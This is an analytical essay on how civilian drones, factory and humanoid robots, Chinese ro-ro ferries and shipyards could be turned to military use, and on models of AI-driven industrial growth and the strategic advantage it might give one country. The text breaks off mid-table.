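Companies sell drones, robots and car ferries in large numbers, unlike separated plutonium, which has few civilian uses and which inspectors can weigh. Armed forces already use or test all three. The less work a civilian product needs before military use, the more an army gains from it. A small commercial drone needs very little, but nobody has yet made a warehouse robot useful in combat.

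### Commercial drones in war

An army can use a shop-bought camera drone on the day it arrives, because soldiers and photographers both need a steady picture from the air. The small attack drones that Ukraine and Russia fly in huge numbers are closely related to hobbyists' racing drones, with an explosive charge added. Both kinds often use motors, batteries, cameras and flight electronics from the same factories, many of them in China. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus, writes in RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* that China makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets inside drone motors.

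Only a drone's explosive charge, jam-resistant radio link and trained crew are specifically military. Jamming soon defeats ordinary commercial radios, so the Russian and Ukrainian armies keep changing their frequencies and software, and some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead. Ukraine's drone makers release new versions within weeks. A small workshop can do most of this work without the original manufacturer's help, so the manufacturer's intentions matter little. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but resellers kept supplying its drones to both armies.

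Ukraine built around 4 million drones and other robotic systems in 2025, according to Urbanski. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts the country's drone output at nearly 5 million. Both are round wartime figures, and most of the drones counted are small and cheap. Russia fired more than 50,000 Shaheds in the same year, which are larger, Iranian-designed drones that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on their targets. The United States has a far bigger arms industry than Ukraine but makes few commercial drones. By mid-2026, manufacturers had delivered fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone programme.

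Urbanski also repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year, about 250 times Ukraine's output, if the government ordered it. With a kilogram of explosive in each, those drones would need a million tonnes of explosive a year, and drone factories make none. The estimate may indicate how many airframes China could build, but it should not be treated as a number of weapons.

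### Alabuga

Russia makes the Geran-2, its version of the Shahed drone, at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan, some 800 kilometres east of Moscow. Russia set up the zone as an industrial park to attract civilian companies. *Inside the Russian Effort to Build 6,000 Attack Drones With Iran's Help* (Bennett and Ilyushina, 2023), published in the Washington Post, reported on documents leaked from the factory, which planned to make 6,000 drones by the summer of 2025. The documents dated from the winter of 2022 to the spring of 2023 and included schematics, personnel records and presentations. According to Euromaidan Press' *Evidence offers proof Russia orders drones from Iran to attack Ukraine*, the factory's code name was "Project Boat", and its engineers called the drones "boats" in their letters.

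The factory relied on students from Alabuga Polytechnic for labour. A smaller plant nearby, Albatross, made a reconnaissance drone mainly for civilian customers, though the Russian military bought some. The polytechnic's website advertised work making drones at Albatross. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga SEZ Foreign Outreach and Student Exploitation Report* (2024) concluded that Albatross was more important as cover for recruiting people to build Shaheds.

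This cover fooled job applicants for longer than it fooled foreign governments. Western officials had disclosed the factory's existence before the Post published the documents, according to the Portland Press Herald's reprint of the story. Recruiters still attract people from around the world by offering education and training, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026). Russia also hid its payments to Iran, sending gold and using intermediary countries to evade sanctions, The Spokesman-Review reported in May 2025.

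Exposure did not slow production. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia plans to make 60,000 long-range drones this year, plus 50,000 decoys. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but the number of Shaheds that Russia fired in 2025 makes the plan believable. Faragasso (2025) reports in *Alabuga Special Economic Zone Post-Attack Analysis and Air Defense Site Identification* that Ukraine sent six explosive-laden aircraft against the site in April 2025, and that Russia shot down nearly all of them before they arrived. That July Russian state television broadcast a tour of the production lines, and the zone's director called the site the largest drone factory in the world (Khomenko, *Inside Russia's Secret Shahed Drone Factory Fueling the War on Ukraine*).

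Alabuga is a weapons factory in a civilian industrial park, so it provides little evidence of how fast a civilian drone maker could switch to making weapons, but more evidence of how a weapons factory gets its parts. The factory began sourcing some components and materials itself, but the first few thousand warheads were to come from Iran under a contract worth $1.75 billion, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024).

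### Factory robots and humanoids

China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, according to counts by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body.

| | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 |
| United States | 34,200 | 38,000 (preliminary) |
| World | 542,000 | 603,000 |

Chinese factories had just over 2 million robots at work by the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The federation's American figure for 2024 is 34,200, as Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025) reported. Urbanski gives 32,200, but the difference is tiny beside China's total. Chinese brands supplied 55 per cent of the robots installed in China in 2025 (Popa, 2026, in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*), so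 the country could keep adding robots even if foreign suppliers stopped selling to it.

Most industrial robots are programmable arms bolted to a factory floor, and their military value lies in what they can make. In 2025 Chinese car makers installed 78,900 robots, and metal and machinery firms installed 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Governments turned these kinds of industry to war work in the 1940s. The same arm that welds car bodies could weld vehicle hulls, but engineers would have to replace its program, its gripper and the fixtures that hold the work.

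Accounts differ on how easily factory robots can be switched to new tasks. Defense One's *Could this breakthrough in robot manufacturing reshape warfare?* described factory robots in 2025 as rigid, hard to adapt and unable to detect their own errors. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* is more optimistic, citing robots at the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn that once fitted home buttons to iPhones and now install microchips. Both can be right, because putting one small part into a phone is much like putting in another, while moving from phones to missiles would be a bigger change. Robots like Foxconn's would shorten only the retooling stage of a conversion to weapons production.

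Mobile robots are closer to something an army could use directly. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). A military depot could use many of these as they are. Humanoids are much rarer. The Chinese market leaders, Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000 in 2025. Chinese firms took close to 90 per cent of the world market, while all American makers combined sold fewer than 500 humanoids.

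### Is a robot workforce a reserve army?

In *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, makes the much bolder claim that a country with enough humanoid robots to run its economy already has an enormous military force. A humanoid learns a new job from a software update, so a robot that stacks shelves in the morning could guard a base by the evening. Such an army would need no recruits or boot camp, and its government could risk machines instead of citizens' lives.

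This is partly right. Each person takes months to train, whereas an engineer can copy a working program to a million robots. Armies have also begun to arm commercial designs. RethinkX cites four-legged robots that the US Marine Corps tested with a rocket launcher, a rifle-carrying robot dog that China's military showed at an exercise in Cambodia in 2024, and Unitree machines that several armies modified without the company's approval. But these were small numbers of machines used in tests and displays, and none had come straight from civilian work.

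RethinkX concedes that a robot needs weapons, hardening and secure command before it can fight. This undermines most of the claim about speed, because only the software can be sent to every robot in an afternoon. If a country had 10 million worker robots and its workshops could fit 10,000 a day with a weapon, a protected radio and a sealed casing, the work would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years. RethinkX also cites the rapid conversion of car plants in the Second World War, but Detroit's engine plants took about 23 months to reach full production.

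Today's robots are also unreliable outside controlled settings. Urbanski cites a Stanford count in which AI-driven robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. A warehouse manager can reduce failures by keeping the floor flat and the boxes a standard size, but an enemy will try to make conditions as difficult as possible. This weakness may not last, since AI is improving quickly and robots already in use could be updated with better software.

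The physical limits will probably change more slowly. Unitree says its G1 humanoid runs for about two hours. A factory can charge its robots in turns, but an army in the field would have to carry and protect batteries and generators. Makers of indoor robots also have little reason to build them to survive mud, heavy rain and shell fragments, since this would raise the price of a robot that will only be used in a warehouse.

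Communications may be the hardest problem to fix after the robots are built. A worker robot can use the building's wireless network and call for human help when it gets stuck. In Ukraine both sides jam radio signals constantly, so a military robot must either keep a protected link or operate without one. It must also resist hijacking. In 2025 security researchers published a flaw in several Unitree models that let an attacker take over a robot over Bluetooth and spread the attack to others nearby. A country that armed millions of identical robots would risk losing them all to one such flaw.

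Armies have hardly used humanoid robots in battle, so nobody knows how they would perform. Urbanski expects aircraft, boats and four-legged robots to do the fighting, and most other military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies. In February a Chinese state-linked firm showed a robot dog with four anti-tank missiles at an arms fair in Riyadh. Its makers designed it as a weapon from the start, which suggests that they did not think a converted work robot would be good enough.

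RethinkX's argument is stronger for work behind the front. Armies need people to load lorries, move ammunition and repair vehicles, and robots that do similar civilian work could help without carrying weapons. Robots that stayed in their factories could also free human workers to become soldiers. But sales of humanoids are still in the thousands, so for now they can make little difference in either role.

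The military potential of civilian robots is public knowledge. Governments and trade bodies publish figures on them, and Urbanski points to a War on the Rocks analysis of the incentives, certificates and purchasing platforms through which China turns commercial technology firms, including Unitree, into military suppliers. The robots share their motors, batteries and sensors with military machines. An outsider would find it harder to learn whether a company had already written combat software or designed a weapon mount, because the company could do both without changing the product it sells.

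### Chinese ferries

China's civilian ships are closer to military use than its robots, and the government has been open about this. In June 2015 it announced technical standards requiring builders of five types of civilian ship to make new vessels suitable for military use in an emergency. The five types are container ships, bulk carriers, break-bulk ships, multipurpose ships and roll-on/roll-off ships, which vehicles board by a ramp. Experts from a ship-classification society and the military spent five years on the standards, according to *New rules mean ships can be used by military* (Zhao, 2015). In 2016 China passed a national defence transport law that obliges international shipping companies to help resupply Chinese forces abroad.

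Roll-on/roll-off ferries matter most for Taiwan, which China claims and has never ruled out taking by force. The Chinese military has too few landing ships to carry all its amphibious units across the strait in a first assault. In early 2023, Kennedy's *RO-RO Ferries and the Expansion of the PLA's Landing Ship Fleet* identified twelve ferries that could probably launch amphibious vehicles at sea. With one battalion on each, they could carry half of the army's main amphibious combat force.

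Almost everything on such a ferry is civilian, including the hull, engines, vehicle decks and cabins. The main exception is the stern ramp. An ordinary ferry's ramp reaches across to a quay, but an amphibious vehicle has to drive down into the water and climb back out, so the navy's partners fitted longer ramps with powerful hydraulics. The only purpose Kennedy could find for these was a landing on Taiwan. On one ferry the special ramp left too little room for commercial lorries, and the owner later put the old one back. Kennedy thinks the military probably keeps such ramps in storage, as Rolls-Royce once proposed to do with spare tools.

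The ferries make poor warships. Many have vehicle lanes 3.1 metres wide, narrower than one of the army's standard amphibious vehicles, which measures 3.36 metres. On some of the largest ferries, the heaviest tanks fit only on the main deck. Funaiole, Hart and colleagues (2023) point out in *China Accelerates Construction of 'Ro-Ro' Vessels, with Potential Military Implications* that the ships are also slow, easy targets that would need heavy protection.

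China's military has used civilian ships in increasingly demanding landing exercises. A ferry first joined an amphibious assault exercise in 2019, as far as is publicly known, and by 2022 observers counted 30 commercial roll-on/roll-off ships in large exercises. *Everything Everywhere All At Once* (Wang, Bernardo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the military practised landings at three places at once, spread over about 360 kilometres, roughly the distance between Taiwan's two main ports, Taipei and Kaohsiung. Six ferries and six deck cargo ships took part near the town of Jiesheng, according to a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025).

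The deck cargo ships were new to this role. *Flooding the Zone* (Shugart and Dahm, 2026) found that the military had previously used them only between ports. They have open decks and shallow hulls, so they can run up to a beach and unload without a port. They could bring in lorries and heavy vehicles that are not amphibious before China had captured a harbour. Many cost less than $3 million to build, according to Army Recognition's *China Converts Civilian Fleet into Wartime Force to Support Rapid Taiwan Invasion*, so China could afford to lose many of them.

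This November, China's military linked eight civilian vessels, four barges and four landing craft, into a floating bridge about 800 metres long. Satellite images showed no purpose-built bridging equipment. But a senior security official told Reuters that barges would be "live targets" in wartime (The Straits Times' *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* (2026)). The official thought the exercise was practice for seizing small islands, and Honrada (2026) interprets it in much the same way in *China's floating-bridge drills don't test a full Taiwan assault*.

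Wang and colleagues warn that using so many dual-use ships makes it harder to tell when an attack is coming. One reason, according to Kennedy, is that ferries have cabins, showers and dining halls, so troops could board well before an invasion and wait in some comfort. That would spread out the loading that analysts watch for. But ferries also have timetables and customers, so passengers would notice if dozens left their usual routes at once, much as Americans noticed the lack of new cars in 1942. Reuters identified the twelve ships of 2025 from satellite images and tracking signals because they had left their usual waters. The greater danger is that rivals would see the ships gather but mistake it for another exercise.

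China announced the ship standards and showed the new ramps on state television. Kennedy found that Chinese military experts write freely about ferries carrying later waves of troops but generally avoid discussing their use in the first assault. American commanders object that using civilian ships this way blurs the legal line between warships and merchant vessels. A Chinese military researcher whom Zhao quoted in 2015 replied, in effect, that Western navies do the same, citing the civilian ships that Britain requisitioned for the Falklands War in 1982. Britain assembled that fleet after the war had begun, whereas China has been fitting ramps and rehearsing with them in peacetime.

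### Shipyards that build both kinds

Chinese yards built 47 per cent of the world's commercial shipping by tonnage in 2022. The state-owned group CSSC builds both merchant ships and the navy's warships, as The Maritime Executive's *Could Civilian Deck Cargo Vessels Carry China's Army to Taiwan?* notes. Merchant orders keep steelworkers, welders and engineers employed when the navy is buying less, and foreign shipowners pay part of the cost. A warship still needs weapons, radars and a hull that can survive damage, which merchant work does not provide.

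Roll-on/roll-off ships have a civilian market because China exports many electric cars and had too few ships to carry them. Funaiole and colleagues counted up to 200 such ships due from Chinese yards between 2023 and 2026, about twice as many as in the previous eight years. Chinese companies had ordered 76 of them, and the car maker BYD had ordered at least six for itself. One yard near Nanjing assembled large hulls from prefabricated blocks in six weeks, though fitting them out took longer.

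The car boom explains these orders better than a military plan does, and many of the ships are for foreign owners. A government that wanted more sealift would still welcome the ships, because it gets them without paying for them. Rivals therefore cannot learn much about China's intentions from the size of the order book. Reinforced ramps are a better clue, because a ship that carries new cars between ports doesn't need them.

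### A law for rapid conversion

On 28 August China revised its National Defence Mobilization Law, effective 1 October. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* translates the law's definition of mobilization as action to "transform economic and social capabilities into national defense strength" and to ensure a rapid change from peace to war. The old law let the government requisition private property, and the new one also lets it expropriate that property. The Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* says an earlier draft called for common civilian and military technical standards, which would make conversion quicker.

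The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) says China could use the law to gather ships for an invasion and to mobilize its civilian AI and drone companies. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, is more restrained. It finds no revolution in the mobilization system, but a significantly greater ability to call up resources quickly, including digital ones. The practical effect will depend on how much companies have prepared, because legal powers do not change physical limits such as the width of a ferry's lanes or the life of a robot's battery.

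The text in People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) also requires local governments to survey their mobilization potential and keep the figures up to date. The results are presumably secret, so rivals would know that China has a list of its convertible industry but not what is on it.

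## How fast industry run by AI could grow

China's surveys will record what its convertible industry can make now. Those figures would soon be out of date if robots could build more robots and factories without human workers. Some researchers expect this to cause an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows many times faster than today. If they are right, one country could have several times as much industry as an equally large rival within a decade, and so several times the capacity to make weapons.

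The number of workers currently limits how much an economy can make. A company that builds a second factory has to hire its staff away from other employers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such AI could also operate robots, because people have done skilled physical work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. Once robots can do every job in a factory, including making robots, the owner can use the first factory's output to build a second, and the output of both to build two more.

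### Three stages and a doubling time

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.) In the first stage, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones that watch what they do and advise them. They guess that this could double each worker's output and triple the efficiency of firms. Office workers moving to manual jobs could double output again, for a total gain of about ten times. Multiplying these gains probably counts some of the improvement twice, since well-run firms already have productive workers. This stage needs no new robots, so a government could use AI this way in existing arms factories.

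In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. The third stage, which is much more speculative, would use atomic-scale machines.

To estimate how fast the second stage would go, Davidson and Hadshar first work out how long factories take to produce new equipment worth as much as they are. In 2022 American manufacturers held about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added about $2.6 trillion of value, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

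Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers could do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure and adds that outside investment could make robot numbers grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow. Davidson and Hadshar raise their figure because new robots would need new factories, then lower it to allow for cheaper design and management. They settle on about a year, though elsewhere in the note they say "a few years".

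Both methods count in dollars, which treats all products as interchangeable. Some of what American manufacturers make, such as frozen pizzas and medicines, is of no use in building a factory.

### What war planners wanted from input-output tables

Binder deals with this problem with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining that smelters buy, and the entry for aircraft includes aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

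According to Binder, war planners funded Leontief's tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making weapons. A planner who wanted another thousand bombers could work out how much more aluminium they would need, then how much more electricity it would take to smelt it, and see which industry would run short first. Such a calculation in 1940 might have given early warning of the aluminium shortage that delayed American aircraft production.

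Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, to find the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could copy itself. In the technical series behind the article, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the calculation starts from an equation for where each industry's output goes:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx* + *c*

Here *x* is the output of each industry, *A* is the goods that industries use up in production, and *D* is the equipment that replaces what wears out. *K* is the equipment each industry needs per unit of output, *g* is the growth rate, and *c* is household consumption. Setting *c* to zero and solving for *g* gives the maximum growth rate. In an economy with only one industry, if a dollar of equipment makes 70 cents of goods a year after other costs, and 10 cents replaces worn-out parts, 60 cents can go into new equipment. Output then doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.6 years,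 or about fourteen months.

The table gives Binder's results for factories that run around the clock, with each row adding another limit to those above it.

| Limit added | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 years |
| Household consumption | 2.2 years |

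The last row depends on how much people choose to save, and Binder expects an arms race to push saving up. All the estimates in the table hold technology fixed, apart from the automation itself. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that redesigning production to do without people could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

This economy would be unusually well suited to making weapons. Machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. By Knorr's test of how closely civilian products resemble military ones, it would have far more military potential than today's economy, even if it were no larger.

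Binder's estimate is close to Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder, among others, with suggesting their first method, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.

### The slow start

The United States could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes too little machinery and metal. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's economy, holding household consumption at its present level. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

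| Energy output compared with today | Factories on today's hours | Factories running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times start from full automation and assume that new plants work as soon as someone pays for them. Realistic construction delays would lengthen the first doubling in the right-hand column to about four years. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth, whereas companies now sell thousands of humanoid robots.

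Machinery and metal production would double within months, long before energy did. A government could therefore gain military capacity earlier than you would expect from the figures for the whole economy. However, any metal it used for tanks would not be available for new factories. Taking over existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because most are already in use or are houses and shops.

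### What a lead is worth

If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an equal rival will produce 2 × 2 = 4 times as much. If output doubles every two years, the country will produce only twice as much with the same lead. With yearly doubling and a six-month lead, it will produce about 1.4 times as much.

A lead is also worth less during the slow start. In Binder's model, a leader on today's working hours reaches four times its original energy output after 6.2 years. A rival two years behind would have roughly doubled its own output by then, so the leader would be ahead by a factor of two. A leader that began with a quarter of its rival's industry would need the full fourfold gain just to draw level. This could matter if the United States leads in AI, since China installs about nine times as many industrial robots. Binder, replying to a reader of *The AI Industrial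 Explosion*, expected China to grow somewhat faster than the United States but had no reliable Chinese data. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

Making weapons early would slow a country's growth because weapons, unlike factories, cannot build anything. Binder estimates that an automated economy doubles about every 12 months if it reinvests all its output, and every 20 months if it reinvests half. Leaving aside household consumption, suppose two countries with equal economies are past the slow start. The first puts half its output into weapons and grows to 8 times its original size in five years, while the second builds only factories and grows to 32 times. If the second then switches half its output to weapons,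 it will make four times as many weapons a year as the first and have the larger stock after about seven months.

Those seven months don't include the time needed to convert industry to making weapons, and the second country would be nearly defenceless until that conversion was done. A country that felt safe enough to wait would still have a strong reason to keep its industry civilian until late.

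### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that the leading country in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. "Decisive strategic advantage" is Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

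If two countries' economies doubled at the same steady rate, one that started twice as large as the other would stay twice as large. Davidson expects growth to accelerate instead, as output pays for more robots and better technology, so that larger economies grow faster. He illustrates this with the equation *Y* = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is how strongly size speeds up growth. If *k* is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they have 4 and 1.33 after five years, and 10 and 1.67 after eight, so the larger country's lead grows from twofold to sixfold. The larger country's output would become infinite at ten years, so the equation can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

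Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could together outgrow it if they also had AGI and traded with one another. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output. He thinks AI could raise the American share that far, and notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half. But such a bloc's factories would be in many countries, and no single government could order them all to make weapons.

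A leader would also depend on foreign suppliers. Chipmakers in many countries, for example, need machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader might recover quickly, or get better terms by threatening to stop trading. In practice the losses would be uneven, and a leader that lost its only source of chipmaking machines might suffer more than its rivals. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also suggested that chip production could hold back growth. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden in one of the tables' larger industries.

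Davidson takes the spread of technology most seriously. Followers can copy a leader's discoveries, and it would be hard to stop them taking apart robots they had bought. American AI companies would also earn more by selling their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. An American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more there. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AI. In wartime the German government could seize the factories, and the American company might be able to switch off the AI that ran them, so neither could count on having both the factories and the AI.

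Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI made the leader's technology advance a hundred times faster than normal, human engineers abroad would still need months to understand a new product. Six months at that pace would equal fifty years of ordinary progress, so the product would be obsolete before they could copy it. Davidson answered that the followers would have powerful AI too, either their own or bought from the leader. Kokotajlo thought they mostly would not have it in time.

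Kokotajlo's argument is more convincing for designs than for quantities. Knowing how to build a much better drone does not provide the factories to make a million of them, and if factories double every year, a six-month lead gives only 1.4 times the output. A leader with technology fifty years ahead might not need many weapons, but the estimates of industrial growth cannot establish that. A larger economy also does not guarantee domination. The United States has a far larger economy than Russia or North Korea but cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons.

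A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the $400 trillion held by everyone else. If it doubled every year instead, the company would need about nine years, and governments would have plenty of time to intervene.

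### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models whether a follower catches up or falls further behind. Sytsma, who works at the research organisation RAND, tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. The gap in quality changes each year by

*φ* + *λ* × (gap in quality) + *β* × (gap in use)

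The first term, *φ*, is the leader's initial advantage, which fades after 3 to 24 months. The last, *β*, is how much developers learn from the use of their AI. The result depends mostly on *λ*, which is negative if followers can copy the leader and positive if better AI helps build still better AI.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The follower's economy tended to catch up in about 20 per cent of runs. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded.

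These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew *λ* evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed from the start that AI leads reinforce themselves. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which followers could copy the leader faster than it pulled away, only 82 ended with a hundredfold gap. In most of those 82, the leader kept spending its extra income on hardware.

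In Sytsma's model, when AI leads reinforced themselves, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, which gives some idea of how long rivals would have to respond. Sytsma also tested a policy in which the follower restricted the leader's access to chips and other hardware once the leader was five times richer. Its strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. The model, which has a single product, leaves out alliances and war, so it cannot show whether a follower would attack while it still could.

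### Why many economists expect slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, as Binder acknowledges in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder thinks this amounts to predicting that AI will not automate nearly all work, a condition his own growth rates depend on. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* also predicts economic growth far below the explosive forecasts, even though it expects an intelligence explosion and much faster scientific progress.

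A common objection is that an economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential task. If robots did everything except repair power lines, a shortage of repairers would eventually stop growth. Binder replies that people who had lost other jobs could do the remaining work. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran out. This does not solve shortages of machines or delays in permits, but a twentyfold increase would be more than enough to upset a military balance.

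Physical work could also take much longer to automate than office work. In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), computers take over cognitive tasks after about 12 years and physical tasks after about 92. The gap follows from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and that computing power grows by 22 per cent a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, computers would take over physical tasks after about 27 years. The example is therefore weak evidence for any particular date, but it shows why a country could lead in AI for years before its factories could run without people.

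*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes robots that people build in ordinary factories from robots that build one another. The number of androids would have to grow by 73.5 per cent a year for 25 years to match the human population by 2050. That rate is close to the maximum of about 75 per cent a year that Binder calculates for an automated economy on today's working hours. So far people have built nearly all the world's robots, and according to Davidson and Hadshar, their number last took six years to double.

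## Could an AI leader hide military potential in civilian robotics?

If robots did build one another at anything like that rate, an AI leader could own far more industry than its rivals and truthfully call nearly all of it civilian. The fear that it could also hide an arsenal there rests on five premises:

1. An AI leader would build vast robot and manufacturing industries for ordinary profit.
2. It could turn these industries to weapons with little physical change.
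3. Until it did, outsiders could not tell the difference.
4. The conversion would be faster than rivals could respond.
5. The weapons would be decisive.

The full argument needs all five claims to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have about a one-in-three chance of being right. A weaker version could still matter, because a leader might overwhelm a small neighbour this way even if unable to defeat a nuclear power.

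### Would the leader build the robots anyway?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes what such an industry might look like, in a story written to be as concrete as possible. In the story, AI far surpasses human experts in late 2027. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI systems direct human workers through phones and smart glasses. Existing factories convert to making robots, which help build better factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

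In the scenario an arms race speeds this up, but profit might be enough. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expects a humanoid's running costs to eventually fall below a dollar an hour, and thinks demand could reach a billion robots a year. An AI leader would therefore need no military motive to build robots, and a spy who stole its business plan would find a genuine commercial case for them.

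Both estimates assume robots that can do a worker's job, which today's robots cannot. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks humanoids are far from being able to do this, and that even Waymo, whose driverless taxis work, will need years to replace most ordinary taxis. This is a good reason to expect delay, though capable robots may still come.

It is less certain that the leader in AI would also own the factories. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) notes that even robots assembled in the United States use mostly foreign motors, sensors and wiring. An American company planning a secret surge in production would have to place very large orders with foreign suppliers, many of them in China, and Chinese officials could infer its plans from those orders. Money would solve part of this problem. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, pointed out in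 Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies combined, excluding Tesla, so it could have bought Ford, though Ford also depends on foreign parts.

### What a software update can change

RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from much more capable AI. An update can change what a robot recognises, how it moves, whether it cooperates with other robots and whose orders it follows.

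A software update cannot supply explosives, rocket fuel, armour or the seeker that guides a missile. It also cannot show that a weapon works, which takes live firing and trials against jamming. The American firm Foundation Future Industries builds humanoids for commercial and military customers, and has tried them in Ukraine for carrying supplies. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* (2026) reports that the firm's chief executive expects to start testing weapons on them in 2027 at the earliest. The firm still has to do this testing even though it works openly and can learn from a war.

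Armed forces also need training. Someone has to develop the robots' combat software, and officers have to learn what the robots can and cannot do. China trains robots for combat in dedicated centres, according to Vision of Humanity. This suggests that the skills robots learn in warehouses are not enough for combat.

The premise is more convincing for robot factories than for the robots they have already sold. RethinkX argues that the capacity to mass-produce robots for the economy is also the capacity to mass-produce them for war. This is roughly right for light drones, apart from fitting the warhead, because drones and robots both need small motors, batteries, cameras and control electronics. It is wrong for missiles and armoured vehicles, which need materials and processes that a robot factory lacks.

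### How a robot factory looks from outside

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes, and the results differ by weapon. The scores below are for a general-purpose robot factory that its owner might convert.

| Attribute | Converted to light drones | Converted to missiles or armoured vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Low: the same halls, machines and small parts | High: rocket motors or heavy armour |
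| Development pathways | Low: similar motors, batteries and software | High: separate designs, materials and tests |
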